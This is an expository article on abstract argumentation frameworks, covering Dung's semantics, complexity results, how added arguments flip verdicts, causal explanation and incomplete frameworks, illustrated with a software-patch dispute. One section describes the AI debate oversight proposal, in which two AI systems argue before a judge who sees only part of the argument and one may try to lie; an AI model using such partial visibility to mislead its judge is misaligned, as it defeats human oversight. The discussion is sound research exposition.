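# Deciding whether a claim is accepted when only part of the argument graph is known

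## Argument graphs, verdicts and AI debates

An argumentation framework is a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. An arrow from X to Y means that X is an objection to Y. Researchers in artificial intelligence and logic use these graphs to work out which arguments a reasoner may accept when the arguments conflict. The standard rules determine the verdict from the shape of the graph alone.

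Those rules require knowing the whole graph. People making decisions rarely do, because some arguments have not come up yet and it may be unclear whether one argument counts against another. The same problem arises in AI safety, where researchers have proposed having two AI systems debate a question before a judge who reads only a small part of what they could have said.

A short dispute about a software patch will serve as the running example.

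| Argument | Statement | Target of its attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | "This patch is safe to ship." | none |
| B | "It crashes on empty input." | C |
| A | "Empty input is rejected earlier." | B |
| D | "That check is off in batch mode." | A |

### Attack, defence and extensions

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines a framework as a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs that record which argument attacks which. For the patch, the arguments are A, B, C and D, and the attacks are (B, C), (A, B) and (D, A). The arguments have no inner structure, and an argument's role is "solely determined by its relations to other arguments", so the graph doesn't record how plausible B is or how well anyone has tested it.

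Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, treat evaluating the graph as a middle stage. It comes after someone has built the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, and before someone turns the accepted arguments into conclusions. Whoever builds the graph therefore has to decide whether batch mode really skips the check. Once the graph includes the attack from D to A, the evaluation doesn't use the evidence behind it.

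Dung calls a set of arguments conflict-free if no member attacks any member, itself included. A set defends an argument X if, for every attacker of X, some member of the set attacks that attacker. Any set, even the empty one, therefore defends an argument that has no attackers. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so someone who holds these arguments can answer every objection to them with arguments from the set.

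In the patch dispute, {A, C} is conflict-free, and A defends C against B. But the set is not admissible, because D attacks A and neither A nor C attacks D. The set {B, D} is admissible because D attacks A, which is B's only attacker, and nothing attacks D. The only other admissible sets are {D} and the empty set.

A semantics is a rule that picks out certain sets of arguments as positions a reasoner could take. These sets are its extensions. Dung defined four kinds:

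- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

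The grounded extension suits a cautious reasoner, who accepts only what every complete extension contains. Preferred extensions suit someone who wants to accept as much as a coherent position allows. Stable semantics requires every argument to be either accepted or rejected.

### Computing the grounded extension

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Dung calls F the characteristic function. A complete extension is then a conflict-free set S with F(S) = S, and the grounded extension is the smallest such set. To find it in a finite framework, start from the empty set and apply F until nothing changes. For the patch:

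- F(∅) = {D}, since D is the only argument without attackers.
- F({D}) = {B, D}, since D attacks A, the only attacker of B.
- F({B, D}) = {B, D}, so the process stops.

A set of arguments defends everything that its subsets defend, so the sets never shrink during the iteration, and with n arguments they can grow at most n times. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses the same iteration to define which arguments are accepted, so the procedure is currently used with language models.

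The grounded extension here is {B, D}, and C is not in it. There is an objection to the patch's safety, and D defeats the only reply to that objection. As Baroni and colleagues point out, every argument in a grounded extension is ultimately there because of arguments that have no attackers, which here means D. Nobody has confirmed that the check is off in batch mode; the graph just contains no objection to that statement. Dung likens this kind of default reasoning to arguing with Nature, where a conclusion stands when there is no counterargument. This is the weak point when only part of a graph is known, because an argument can lack attackers simply because nobody has raised them yet.

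### Labels

Caminada's *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation* restates the semantics with three labels. An argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Any other argument is undecided. Caminada showed that the labellings that meet these conditions correspond one to one with the complete extensions. The members of the extension are in, the arguments they attack are out, and the rest are undecided.

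Labels are usually quicker to work with than sets. D has no attackers, so it is in. That puts A out, which puts B in, which puts C out. No other labelling of the patch graph meets the conditions, so the claim of safety fails on the full graph.

### Two arguments that attack each other

Dung uses the Nixon diamond, an old example from the study of default reasoning. Let R be "Nixon is not a pacifist, since he is a Republican" and Q be "Nixon is a pacifist, since he is a Quaker". Each attacks the other. Caminada's conditions allow three labellings: R in and Q out, Q in and R out, or both undecided. The semantics differ in which of these labellings they keep.

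| Semantics | Labellings it keeps | Extensions for R and Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | all that meet the two conditions | ∅, {R}, {Q} |
| Grounded | the one with the most undecided | ∅ |
| Preferred | those with as many in as possible | {R}, {Q} |
| Stable | those with nothing undecided | {R}, {Q} |

When a graph has several extensions, the question "is R accepted?" is ambiguous. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and skeptically accepted if it belongs to every extension. Under preferred semantics, R and Q are both credulously accepted, and neither is skeptically accepted. Credulous acceptance is a weak status because two arguments can both have it even when no coherent position contains them together.

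The choice of semantics matters more when both sides of a conflict defend the same argument. Suppose R and Q also each attack an argument X, which attacks Y. The preferred extensions are {R, Y} and {Q, Y}, so Y is skeptically accepted even though R and Q remain in dispute. The grounded extension is still empty, which leaves Y undecided.

The preferred verdict often seems intuitively right in cases like this. In an example Caminada discusses, Lars has a Norwegian mother and a Dutch father and cannot hold both nationalities. Norwegians and the Dutch both like ice-skating, so it seems that Lars likes ice-skating whichever nationality he has. Caminada doubts that this settles the matter. The inference needs one of the two conflicting arguments to be in, and some frameworks have no labelling that uses only in and out. A reasoner can coherently leave both arguments undecided, and Caminada thinks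 it is a poor reason to ignore this position that it accepts fewer arguments than it could. Under complete semantics, where that position counts, an argument is skeptically accepted exactly when it belongs to the grounded extension. A decision-maker who wants to accept only arguments that every coherent position accepts should therefore use the grounded extension, though this leaves more cases undecided.

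A framework may have no stable extension even when it has a preferred one. *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, by Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues, gives an example with seven arguments, one of which attacks itself and has no other attacker. No conflict-free set can contain that argument or attack it, so the framework has no stable extension, although it does have a preferred extension of three arguments. "Every stable extension contains X" is then trivially true for each of the seven arguments, while "some stable extension contains X" is false for all of them. The paper therefore also studies a stricter form of skeptical acceptance, which requires that at least one extension exist.

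None of this affects the patch dispute, because its graph has no cycles. Dung proved that a framework without an infinite chain of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A finite graph meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles. Every semantics therefore gives {B, D} for the patch graph, and credulous and skeptical acceptance coincide. The status of C can change only if the graph changes.

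### How hard the questions are

A person can easily check four arguments by hand, but a framework with 100 arguments has 2^100 sets of arguments, roughly 10^30, which is too many for a computer to go through. Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by whether they can be answered without such a search.

A question is in P if some algorithm answers it in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of the input's size. The question "Does the grounded extension contain C?" is in P because the iteration above stops after at most n rounds and each round is quick.

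NP is the class of "is there a ...?" questions where a proposed answer is quick to check. An example is "Is there an admissible set that contains X?", which is equivalent to asking whether X is credulously accepted under preferred semantics. Finding such a set may take a long search, but checking that a given set is conflict-free and defends its members is easy. coNP is the class of "does this hold for all ...?" questions, where a single counterexample, also quick to check, proves that the answer is no. For example, a stable extension without X is a counterexample to "Do all stable extensions contain X?"

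Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder, because even checking that a set is preferred means ruling out every larger admissible set. An argument X is skeptically accepted exactly when every admissible set that lacks X is contained in a larger admissible set. Questions of the form "for all x, is there a y such that ...?" are in the class Π2, and those of the form "is there an x such that for all y ...?" are in Σ2. These two classes form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP form the first, and each further level adds one more alternation between "for all" and "there is".

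*Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, by Dvořák and Dunne, collects the results for the semantics defined above. "Complete" after the name of a class means that the question belongs to the class and is among its hardest, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other question in the class. This use of the word is unrelated to complete extensions.

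| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Skeptical acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π2-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Dvořák and Dunne follow the standard assumption that higher levels really are harder. These are also worst-case results. On a graph without cycles, every problem in the table is only as hard as computing the grounded extension. Gaps in the graph can make the problems harder, because a question such as "is there a way of filling the gaps so that ...?" can add another quantifier. Baumeister and colleagues find that some versions reach the third level.

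### AI debate

AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check directly. In the version described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win. Later versions also use a weaker AI model as the judge. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter. In their example about choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is an enormous tree of points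 and counterpoints, and the transcript is one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. If each claim breaks into q sub-claims and this repeats to depth d, exploring the whole tree takes about q^d steps (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*), which is about a million for ten sub-claims at each of six levels. In the experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so the judge ruled on 600 words or fewer.

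Like the patch dispute, the holiday debate is a chain in which each statement attacks the one before it. We can naturally treat all the arguments the debaters could make as an argumentation framework, and the arguments and attacks they have stated by the time the judge rules as its revealed part. The fit is loose in one respect, since an argument without attackers is automatically in, whereas a human judge may disbelieve a statement that nobody has challenged.

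Irving and colleagues say a debate should continue until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's certainty is not enough reason to stop, since someone who has forgotten about the passport may find Bali obviously right after two statements. A fixed limit on turns does not ensure that the debate gets far enough either. If a debate about the patch runs out of turns after A, the judge never reads D, the argument that puts C out in the full graph.

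## How one added argument changes a verdict

A judge who has read C, B and A in the patch dispute accepts the claim that the patch is safe, but rejects it after also reading D. From the first statement of the dispute onward, the verdict on C changes with each added argument.

| Arguments stated so far | Labels | Grounded extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | C in | {C} |
| C, B | B in, C out | {B} |
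| C, B, A | A in, B out, C in | {A, C} |
| C, B, A, D | D in, A out, B in, C out | {B, D} |

The verdict on C changed even though nobody withdrew a statement. In mathematics, a theorem that follows from some axioms still follows after we add more, and logicians call such reasoning monotonic. Argumentation is nonmonotonic, because adding an argument can overturn a conclusion and adding another can restore it. Distance from the claim doesn't weaken the effect. D is three attacks away from C and flips its verdict just as B did.

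### Where the nonmonotonicity comes from

The characteristic function F, which collects the arguments that a set defends, is monotone, meaning that if S is a subset of T, then F(S) is a subset of F(T). This holds only within one graph. A new argument changes the graph and therefore the function, which is why a procedure built on a monotone function gives nonmonotonic verdicts. For example, F(∅) = {C} when C stands alone, but after B is added, the new function F′ gives F′(∅) = {B}.

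Adding an argument Z can both weaken and strengthen defences. If Z attacks an argument, a set that used to defend that argument may no longer do so, because it must now answer Z as well. But a set that includes Z may answer objections that nothing answered before. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) uses the fact that a set of old arguments can defend an old argument after the addition only if it did so before, so any new defence of an old argument must include Z.

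### The propagation rule

In a finite graph without cycles, every argument is either in or out, so the effect of adding an argument is easy to trace. An argument T is in if none of its attackers are in, and out otherwise. If one attacker of T changes its label and the others keep theirs, T's label changes too if all the others are out. Otherwise T stays out.

- If the attacker goes from out to in, the count rises by one. T changes only if the count was zero, that is, only if T was in. It then goes out.
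- If the attacker goes from in to out, the count falls by one. T changes only if the count was one, that is, only if this was T's sole accepted attacker. It then comes in.

An argument that is out has no effect on its targets, just like an argument that nobody has made. We can therefore treat a new argument as one that was out until now. If it is in when added, we apply the rule to its targets, then to the targets of any argument whose label changed, and so on. If it is out, no other label changes.

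Sometimes several attackers of T change together because the new argument reaches T by more than one route. We then need the final count, so we should relabel each argument only after relabeling all its attackers. An argument keeps its label if no path of attacks leads to it from the new one. *Constraints and changes* (Doutre and Mailly, 2018), a survey of work on changing frameworks, describes methods that save computation by separating the affected part of a graph from the rest.

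The verdict in the patch dispute flips at every step because the arguments form a chain. Each argument has at most one attacker, so a change in one argument's status changes the next, all the way to C. Most real disputes branch. Suppose someone raises a second objection to the patch, E ("It deletes saved settings"), or gives a second reply to B, G ("The crash report came from an older version"). Here is the effect of D in each case.

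| Graph before D | Labels before D | Labels after D | Where the change stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, B, A and E | A in, B out, E in, C out | D in, A out, B in, E in, C out | at C, which was already out because of E |
| C, B, A and G | A in, G in, B out, C in | D in, A out, G in, B out, C in | at B, which G still keeps out |

In both graphs, D defeats A, as it did in the chain, but the verdict on C stays the same. When E is present, D also causes B to be accepted again, but C was already rejected.

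One accepted attacker is enough to overturn an accepted claim, but a rejected claim with k accepted attackers becomes accepted only when all k are rejected. If every argument attacks just one other, a new argument can change verdicts only along a single path to the claim. It can therefore get at most one of the k attackers rejected, and reversing the claim's rejection takes at least k new arguments. A new argument that attacks several others can get more than one of the k attackers rejected.

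Counting the attacks along each path from a new argument to a claim is a quick way to check whether the addition can harm the claim. Cayrol and colleagues say that Z indirectly attacks X if some path from Z to X has an odd number of attacks. They prove that an argument in the grounded extension stays there if the new argument does not indirectly attack it, even if the graph has cycles. G is two attacks away from C, so it can only help C. Dung calls an argument controversial if it has both an odd and an even path to the same target, and path lengths alone don't determine how such an argument affects that target.

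### Additions to graphs with cycles

In a graph with cycles, adding an argument can also decide one that was undecided. For example, the Republican argument about Nixon (R) and the Quaker argument (Q) attack each other, so both are undecided. Suppose we add N, "Nixon volunteered for the navy, so his Quaker upbringing is weak evidence of his views", which attacks Q. Nothing attacks N, so N is in, Q is out and R is in. The grounded extension grows from ∅ to {N, R}, which also replaces {R} and {Q} as the only preferred extension.

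The new argument can have this effect without being accepted itself. In a variant from Cayrol and colleagues, written here with R and Q, the new argument attacks Q, and R attacks the new argument. Only R could defend Q against this attack, but R and Q conflict. So {R} becomes the only preferred extension, and the new argument is not accepted. The grounded extension is still empty, because every argument in the graph has an attacker. Two judges who use different semantics could therefore disagree on whether the addition settled anything.

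Adding an argument that is in mutual attack with existing ones can also end another argument's skeptical acceptance, even when every old extension remains. Suppose again that R and Q attack each other, both attack X, and X attacks Y, so that the preferred extensions are {R, Y} and {Q, Y}. Now add an argument P that attacks R and Q, and that both attack in return. The two old extensions remain, and {P, X} joins them. Y is still credulously accepted but no longer skeptically accepted, because the new extension does not contain it.

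Stable semantics has its own weakness, since one unrelated argument can eliminate every stable extension. The patch graph has {B, D} as a stable extension. If we add the sentence "This sentence is false" as an argument S that attacks only itself, the framework no longer has a stable extension, because no conflict-free set can contain S or attack it. Every argument, including C, is then skeptically accepted, but only trivially. The grounded and preferred extensions both remain {B, D}. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation*, note that a finite framework can lack a stable extension only if it has a cycle of odd length, and a self-attack is a cycle of length one.

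### Expansions and what survives them

These examples only add to the graph, so they are expansions. *Expanding Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumann and Brewka, 2010) studies what happens to extensions when finitely many new arguments are added. It introduces kinds of expansion that differ in the attacks that come with the new arguments.

- A normal expansion adds at least one argument, and every new attack involves a new argument. The old arguments keep exactly the attacks they had among themselves.
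- A strong expansion is a normal expansion in which no old argument attacks a new one.
- A weak expansion is a normal expansion in which no new argument attacks an old one.

Each step of the patch dispute is a strong expansion, since the new argument attacks an old one and is not itself attacked. A normal expansion may be neither strong nor weak. For example, when P was added to R and Q, attacks ran in both directions between P and the old arguments.

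Baumann and Brewka proved monotonicity results for a special class of expansions, covering the number of extensions and which arguments count as justified. Hermann (2012), in *Äquivalenz schwach expandierter Argumentationsframeworks in ausgewählten Semantiken*, states the theorem for weak expansions, which he credits to Baumann. It applies to any directional semantics, meaning one in which an argument's status depends on the arguments with a path of attacks to it and not on the arguments it attacks. Grounded, complete and preferred semantics are directional. For such a semantics, a weak expansion has three effects:

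1. The number of extensions does not fall.
2. Every old extension is part of some new extension.
3. Every new extension consists of an old extension and possibly some new arguments.

Under a directional semantics, a weak expansion doesn't change the verdicts on the old arguments. Hermann gives the example of a legal order in which the constitution outranks every statute. Passing a statute that conflicts with the constitution puts only the statute's standing in question. The liar sentence S shows why the theorem needs directionality. Adding S is a weak expansion, yet it removed the only stable extension, so stable semantics isn't directional.

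The theorem has little direct use in debates, where people mostly make new arguments to attack old ones. Baumann and colleagues call weak expansions more of an academic exercise and regard strong expansions as typical of debates in which a speaker rebuts the other side. *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* (Baumann, 2012) shows a limit on deliberate attempts to obtain a verdict. Under stable, preferred or complete semantics, if no extension contains a given set of arguments, no weak expansion can produce one that does.

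Cayrol and colleagues give a condition that is easier to meet. Let E be a non-empty grounded extension. If a new argument Z attacks no member of E, every member stays in the grounded extension, no matter how many rejected or undecided arguments Z attacks. The extension then doesn't change if E does not defend Z. If E defends Z, the extension gains Z and any arguments that Z's attacks help to defend.

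In the full patch graph, the grounded extension is {B, D}, so a single new argument can overturn the verdict against C only by attacking B or D. Further attacks on A or C cannot do this. Anyone looking for information that might overturn a grounded verdict can therefore focus on objections to the accepted arguments. If the grounded extension is empty, adding the new argument Z changes it exactly when Z has no attackers.

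### A typology of changes

Cayrol and colleagues also classify how adding a single argument can change the set of extensions as a whole. They require the new argument to interact with at least one old argument and not to attack itself. The examples below use preferred semantics.

| Change | Extensions before and after | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive | none, several or only the empty set before; exactly one after, and it is not empty | N joins R and Q: {R} and {Q} give way to {N, R} |
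| Restrictive | fewer after, but at least two | an alibi clears one of three suspects who accuse each other: three become two |
| Questioning | more after, and at least two | Q joins R: {R} becomes {R} and {Q} |
| Destructive | at least one non-empty extension before; none, or only the empty set, after | V attacks W; the new Z attacks V, and W attacks Z: {V} becomes ∅ |
| Expansive | the same number, and each new one strictly contains an old one | G joins C, B and A: {A, C} becomes {A, C, G} |
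| Conservative | exactly the same | an argument that attacks nothing, and that D attacks, joins the patch graph: {B, D} stays |
| Altering | the same number, but some old extension is not contained in any new one | D joins C, B and A: {A, C} becomes {B, D} |

Under grounded semantics a change is never restrictive or questioning, since there is always exactly one extension. All three additions in the patch dispute are altering. The destructive example closes a cycle of three attacks, from V to W to Z and back to V, after which no argument can be defended. Cayrol and colleagues show that adding one argument empties the grounded extension exactly when the new argument attacks every argument that had no attackers and some argument attacks the new one. In the full patch graph D is the only argument without attackers, so adding an argument that attacks D and is attacked by D leaves every argument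 undecided.

Cayrol and colleagues suggest that the chair of a discussion could use the typology, asking for expansive arguments to open up the debate or allowing only restrictive or decisive ones to narrow it. But the classification is little help in deciding whether a particular claim is accepted. Adding D to the graph that contained E changed the grounded extension from {A, E} to {B, D, E}. That change is altering, yet C was out before and after it. Likewise, knowing that a change is decisive means knowing that it settles the dispute, but not which side wins. To follow one claim through a debate, we still need the propagation rule or a new labelling.

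### Which arguments a verdict depends on

Lawyers use the but-for test to check whether an outcome would have occurred without a given factor. In an argument graph, this means removing one argument and checking whether the verdict changes. The test fails when two arguments are each enough to defeat a claim, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose B and E both attack C and neither has an attacker. Under the propagation rule, C is out, and it stays out if only one of them is removed. By the but-for test, the verdict depends on neither objection, although C would be in if both were missing.

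Backup arguments cause a related problem called preemption. Let C, B and A be as before, and let H be "The patch's error handler prevents the crash", which attacks B. A attacks both B and H, since a handler never runs on input that something else has already rejected. On this graph A is in, H and B are out, and C is in. If we remove A, H comes in and keeps B out, so C stays in. The but-for test therefore does not count A as a cause of C's acceptance, even though A was the only accepted argument that attacked B.

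Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, replace the test with a definition of actual causality that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed for causal models. They turn the usual labelling conditions into equations, one for each argument, which compute its label from its attackers' labels. An intervention fixes the labels of some chosen arguments, whatever their attackers' labels are, and then recomputes the others. A set of labels is an actual cause of a verdict if it meets three conditions:

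1. The labels and the verdict hold in the original labelling.
2. Changing one or more of the labels changes the verdict, if necessary while certain other arguments, called witnesses, stay fixed at their original labels.
3. No smaller part of the set meets conditions 1 and 2.

In the example with two objections to C, the cause of C being out is "B is in and E is in". Changing both labels to out brings C in. Changing only one of them does not, even with witnesses, because the other objection was already in. In the example with the backup argument, if we hold H fixed at out as a witness and change A to out, B has no accepted attacker, so B comes in and puts C out. "A is in" is therefore a cause of C's acceptance. The paper's preemption example has two more arguments but works the same way.

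Liu and colleagues prove that every but-for cause is also a cause under their definition. They also show that if an accepted argument has attackers but attacks nothing, it always has at least one cause consisting of other accepted arguments, whereas the but-for test sometimes finds none. Their definition covers all three labels, but they develop their method of explanation only for arguments labelled in. The definition is also permissive, since condition 2 accepts any witnesses that work. They leave the question of where suitable witnesses lie in the graph to future work. In graphs with cycles, an intervention can allow several labellings, and their method requires the verdict to change in only one of them.

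A reviewer who deletes arguments one at a time could conclude that B and E are both harmless to C, discard both, and unexpectedly reverse the verdict. Testing sets of arguments avoids this mistake but still covers only arguments in the graph. Once C, B and A have been made, the acceptance of C also depends on nobody having made argument D, and intervening on the three labels cannot reveal this.

### Arguments that bring others with them

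Everything so far assumes that arguments can arrive one at a time. Prakken (2023), in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics*, objects that they often can't, because people build arguments from premises and rules. He works in ASPIC+, a formal system with strict rules, which hold without exception, and defeasible rules, which allow exceptions. One argument can attack another by contradicting an uncertain premise, by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or by showing that such a rule does not apply. Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on the strength of the arguments.

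Once arguments have this structure, a new premise adds every argument it makes possible. Suppose a defender of the patch answers B with "The release has no input module, so no empty input can reach the patch". This reply defeats B. But if the patch reads its settings through the same module, the new premise also supports "The patch cannot load its settings", which attacks C. C would be accepted if the defender could add the reply alone, as on the abstract graph, but it is not accepted when both arguments are added. Prakken constructs a similar formal case, in which the only available defence of a claim always adds a new attacker of that claim.

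Attacks come in groups too, because an argument that defeats part of a larger argument also defeats the larger one. Some arguments have no possible attackers, such as those that use only strict rules and premises that count as certain, but a purely abstract analysis would let us add an attacker anyway.

Prakken proposes stating in advance which arguments could ever be made, as a universal framework, and allowing only expansions that respect the structure of arguments. The contents of the universal framework depend on the setting. In medical diagnosis, the general knowledge may be fixed while test results come in, whereas in an online debate people can assert almost any premise or rule. His objection undermines the step from "one well-placed argument would flip the verdict" to "someone could make that argument and nothing else". The propagation rule still works for a batch of new arguments,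 as long as we use the final counts.

### Justified and warranted belief

The philosopher John Pollock, who published one of the first formal accounts of defeasible reasoning in 1987, distinguished two standards for beliefs. A belief is justified if it survives all the arguments the reasoner has built so far. It is warranted if it would survive once the reasoner had built every argument the available information allows. In the patch dispute, C is justified after the first and third statements but not after the second and fourth, so if there are no other arguments, C was never warranted.

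Pollock's distinction between justified and warranted claims separates unfinished reasoning from missing information. Suppose the reviewer has documentation showing that the check is off in batch mode, but has not yet connected this with A. Then C is justified for now but unwarranted, and more thought would reveal the problem. If instead nobody has looked at how batch mode works, the reviewer cannot build D from what is known. C may then be both justified and warranted, and only new evidence could change that.

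With finitely many possible arguments, a reasoner who keeps going eventually reaches a stage where the justified beliefs are exactly the warranted ones, but the labelling doesn't show when this has happened. In the patch graph, every argument had a definite label after both the third and fourth statements, yet the verdicts on C were opposite. If the chain of objections went on forever, C would keep switching between in and out. Every argument in the infinite chain has an attacker, so its grounded extension is empty. C would therefore be undecided in the whole graph, even though it had a definite label at every finite stage.

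## Frameworks with uncertain arguments and attacks

A reviewer often knows of an argument without knowing whether it applies. Suppose the patch's reviewer is sure of C and B. A colleague thinks that an earlier check rejects empty input (A) but hasn't looked at the code, and someone else vaguely remembers that the check is off in batch mode (D). In an ordinary argumentation framework, the reviewer must either include A and D or leave them out. An incomplete framework lets the reviewer include them as uncertain.

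Baumeister and colleagues define an incomplete framework by four sets:

- Arg, the definite arguments, which certainly exist
- Arg?, the uncertain arguments, which may or may not exist
- Att, the definite attacks, which exist whenever both the attacker and its target do
- Att?, the uncertain attacks, which may be missing even when the attacker and its target both exist

For the patch, Arg = {B, C}, Arg? = {A, D}, Att = {(B, C), (A, B), (D, A)}, and Att? is empty.

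A definite attack still drops out of the graph if either of its arguments does. The attack (D, A) means that D would count against A. If there turns out to be no earlier check, A drops out, and so does the attack. Baumeister and colleagues call such attacks conditionally definite. The attack (B, C) connects two definite arguments, so it never drops out. The reviewer would mark (D, A) itself as uncertain only if there were a further doubt about it, such as whether anyone will run this release in batch mode.

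An argument can be uncertain because nobody has made it yet, or because the reasoner doesn't know whether an opponent is aware of it. Speakers also leave premises unstated, and listeners who fill them in differently end up with different arguments. The definition doesn't distinguish between these cases or assign a probability to any of them.

### Completions

A completion is an ordinary framework in which each uncertain argument and attack is either included or left out. Its set of arguments, Arg*, consists of all of Arg and any subset of Arg?, and its attacks are all the definite attacks between members of Arg* and any subset of the uncertain attacks between them. The patch has four completions.

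| Uncertain arguments present | Attacks | In | Out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | (B, C) | B | C |
| A | (B, C), (A, B) | A, C | B |
| D | (B, C) | B, D | C |
| A and D | (B, C), (A, B), (D, A) | B, D | A, C |

C is accepted only when A is present and D is absent, so it is possibly but not necessarily accepted. In the third completion, D is present but has nothing to attack, so B and C have the same status as if D were absent.

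Each further uncertain argument doubles the number of completions, so n uncertain arguments give 2^n, which is more than a billion for n = 30. If attacks are uncertain too, 2 to the power of the number of uncertain elements is only an upper bound, because an attack can be present only when both its endpoints are. If (D, A) is uncertain as well as A and D, the patch has three uncertain elements but five completions instead of eight, because (D, A) can vary only when A and D are both present.

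### Origins in merging several people's graphs

*On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues, 2007) examines which arguments a group should accept when each member supplies a graph. Voting on the members' verdicts can give a poor answer. Suppose A attacks B and B attacks C. One reviewer knows only B and C, and therefore rejects C. Another knows only A and B, so C gets no votes. But when the two graphs are joined, C is accepted because A defeats B, the only objection to C.

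Joining the members' graphs keeps an attack that only one member sees, even if 999 others have considered the same two arguments and see no attack between them. Coste-Marquis and colleagues therefore expand each member's graph into a partial framework, which sorts every ordered pair of arguments into attack, non-attack or ignorance. A member who knows both arguments and drew no arrow has judged that there is no attack. A member who had not heard of one of them can adopt the view of those who know both, if they all agree, and otherwise records ignorance. The merged result is the set of ordinary graphs closest to all the partial ones. Each pair of arguments adds 1 to the distance between two graphs if one records an attack and the other a non-attack, and adds 1/2 if only one graph records ignorance.

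Coste-Marquis and colleagues also introduced completions, which are the ordinary graphs that a partial framework allows. Baumeister and colleagues later suggested a simpler way to merge graphs, which marks an element as definite if every member's graph contains it and as uncertain otherwise. Unlike partial frameworks, this method doesn't distinguish an attack that 999 members considered and rejected from one that 999 members never thought about, and marks both as uncertain.

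Also in 2007, Cayrol, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex defined extensions directly on partial frameworks, without going through completions. Mailly (2021), in *Extension-Based Semantics for Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, extends their approach to uncertain arguments and develops an optimistic and a pessimistic version. Under the optimistic version, only definite attacks by definite arguments count as threats, while under the pessimistic version every attack that might exist does. In both, only definite arguments and definite attacks count as a defence. For the patch, the largest acceptable set is {A, B, D} under the optimistic version and {D} under the pessimistic one. The optimistic set contains both A and B, although A attacks B in every completion that contains A, so it is not an extension of any completion. Mailly shows that, apart from one case left open, these semantics are no harder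 to compute than ordinary ones, whereas reasoning over completions often is.

Most later work still uses completions. Partial frameworks had uncertain attacks but no uncertain arguments. In 2015, Baumeister and co-authors studied uncertain attacks in one paper and uncertain arguments in another. *Complexity of Verification in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumeister, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined the two into the model defined above.

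### Doubts that depend on each other

In the basic model, each uncertain argument or attack can be present or absent independently of the others, except that an attack cannot be present if either of its endpoints is missing. In many real cases, the presence of one uncertain element depends on the presence of another.

Sometimes we know that two arguments conflict but not which one attacks the other. X may attack Y, Y may attack X, or both, which makes three possible graphs. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) proves that no basic incomplete framework has exactly these three completions. If either attack is definite, it appears in every completion, and if both are uncertain, there is a fourth completion with no attack. Rich incomplete frameworks therefore add a category for conflicts of unknown direction. This doesn't raise the complexity of deciding acceptance,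 since a completion is as easy to guess as before.

Doubts about different arguments can also be linked. The patch's third completion, with D but without A, makes little sense if people only ever raise D in reply to A. Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro introduced three kinds of dependency in 2021, which Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, restates for uncertain attacks:

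- OR(S): at least one element of S is present.
- NAND(S): at least one element of S is absent.
- IMPLY(S, T): if every element of S is present, so is at least one element of T.

*Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) uses dependencies between uncertain arguments. For the patch, IMPLY({D}, {A}) removes the third completion and leaves the three stages of the dispute after B. A conflict of unknown direction is also a dependency, an OR on the two opposite attacks.

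Another approach attaches a logical formula to the framework and discards every completion that violates it. Suppose a bug report describes a single fault, and the reviewer can't tell whether it is the crash (B) or the deletion of saved settings (E). There are two possible graphs, one in which only B attacks C and one in which only E does. A basic framework must make C definite and both B and E uncertain, which also allows a graph with neither objection and a graph with both. Conflicts of unknown direction can't exclude these two extra graphs, but the formula "exactly one of B and E is present" does. Mailly (2022), in *On Incompleteness in Abstract Argumentation*, discusses a case with the same structure and shows that these constrained frameworks can represent any finite set of graphs. The construction marks every argument and attack as uncertain and adds a formula describing the wanted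 graphs one by one. In the worst case that formula is exponentially long, so the framework may be no shorter than a list of the graphs.

### Probabilities

A probabilistic framework gives each uncertain element its own probability p of being present. The usual version assumes that the elements are independent, so the probability of a completion is the product of p for each uncertain element that is present and 1 − p for each one that is absent. If A and D each have probability 1/2, every completion of the patch has probability 1/4, and the probability that C is in is also 1/4.

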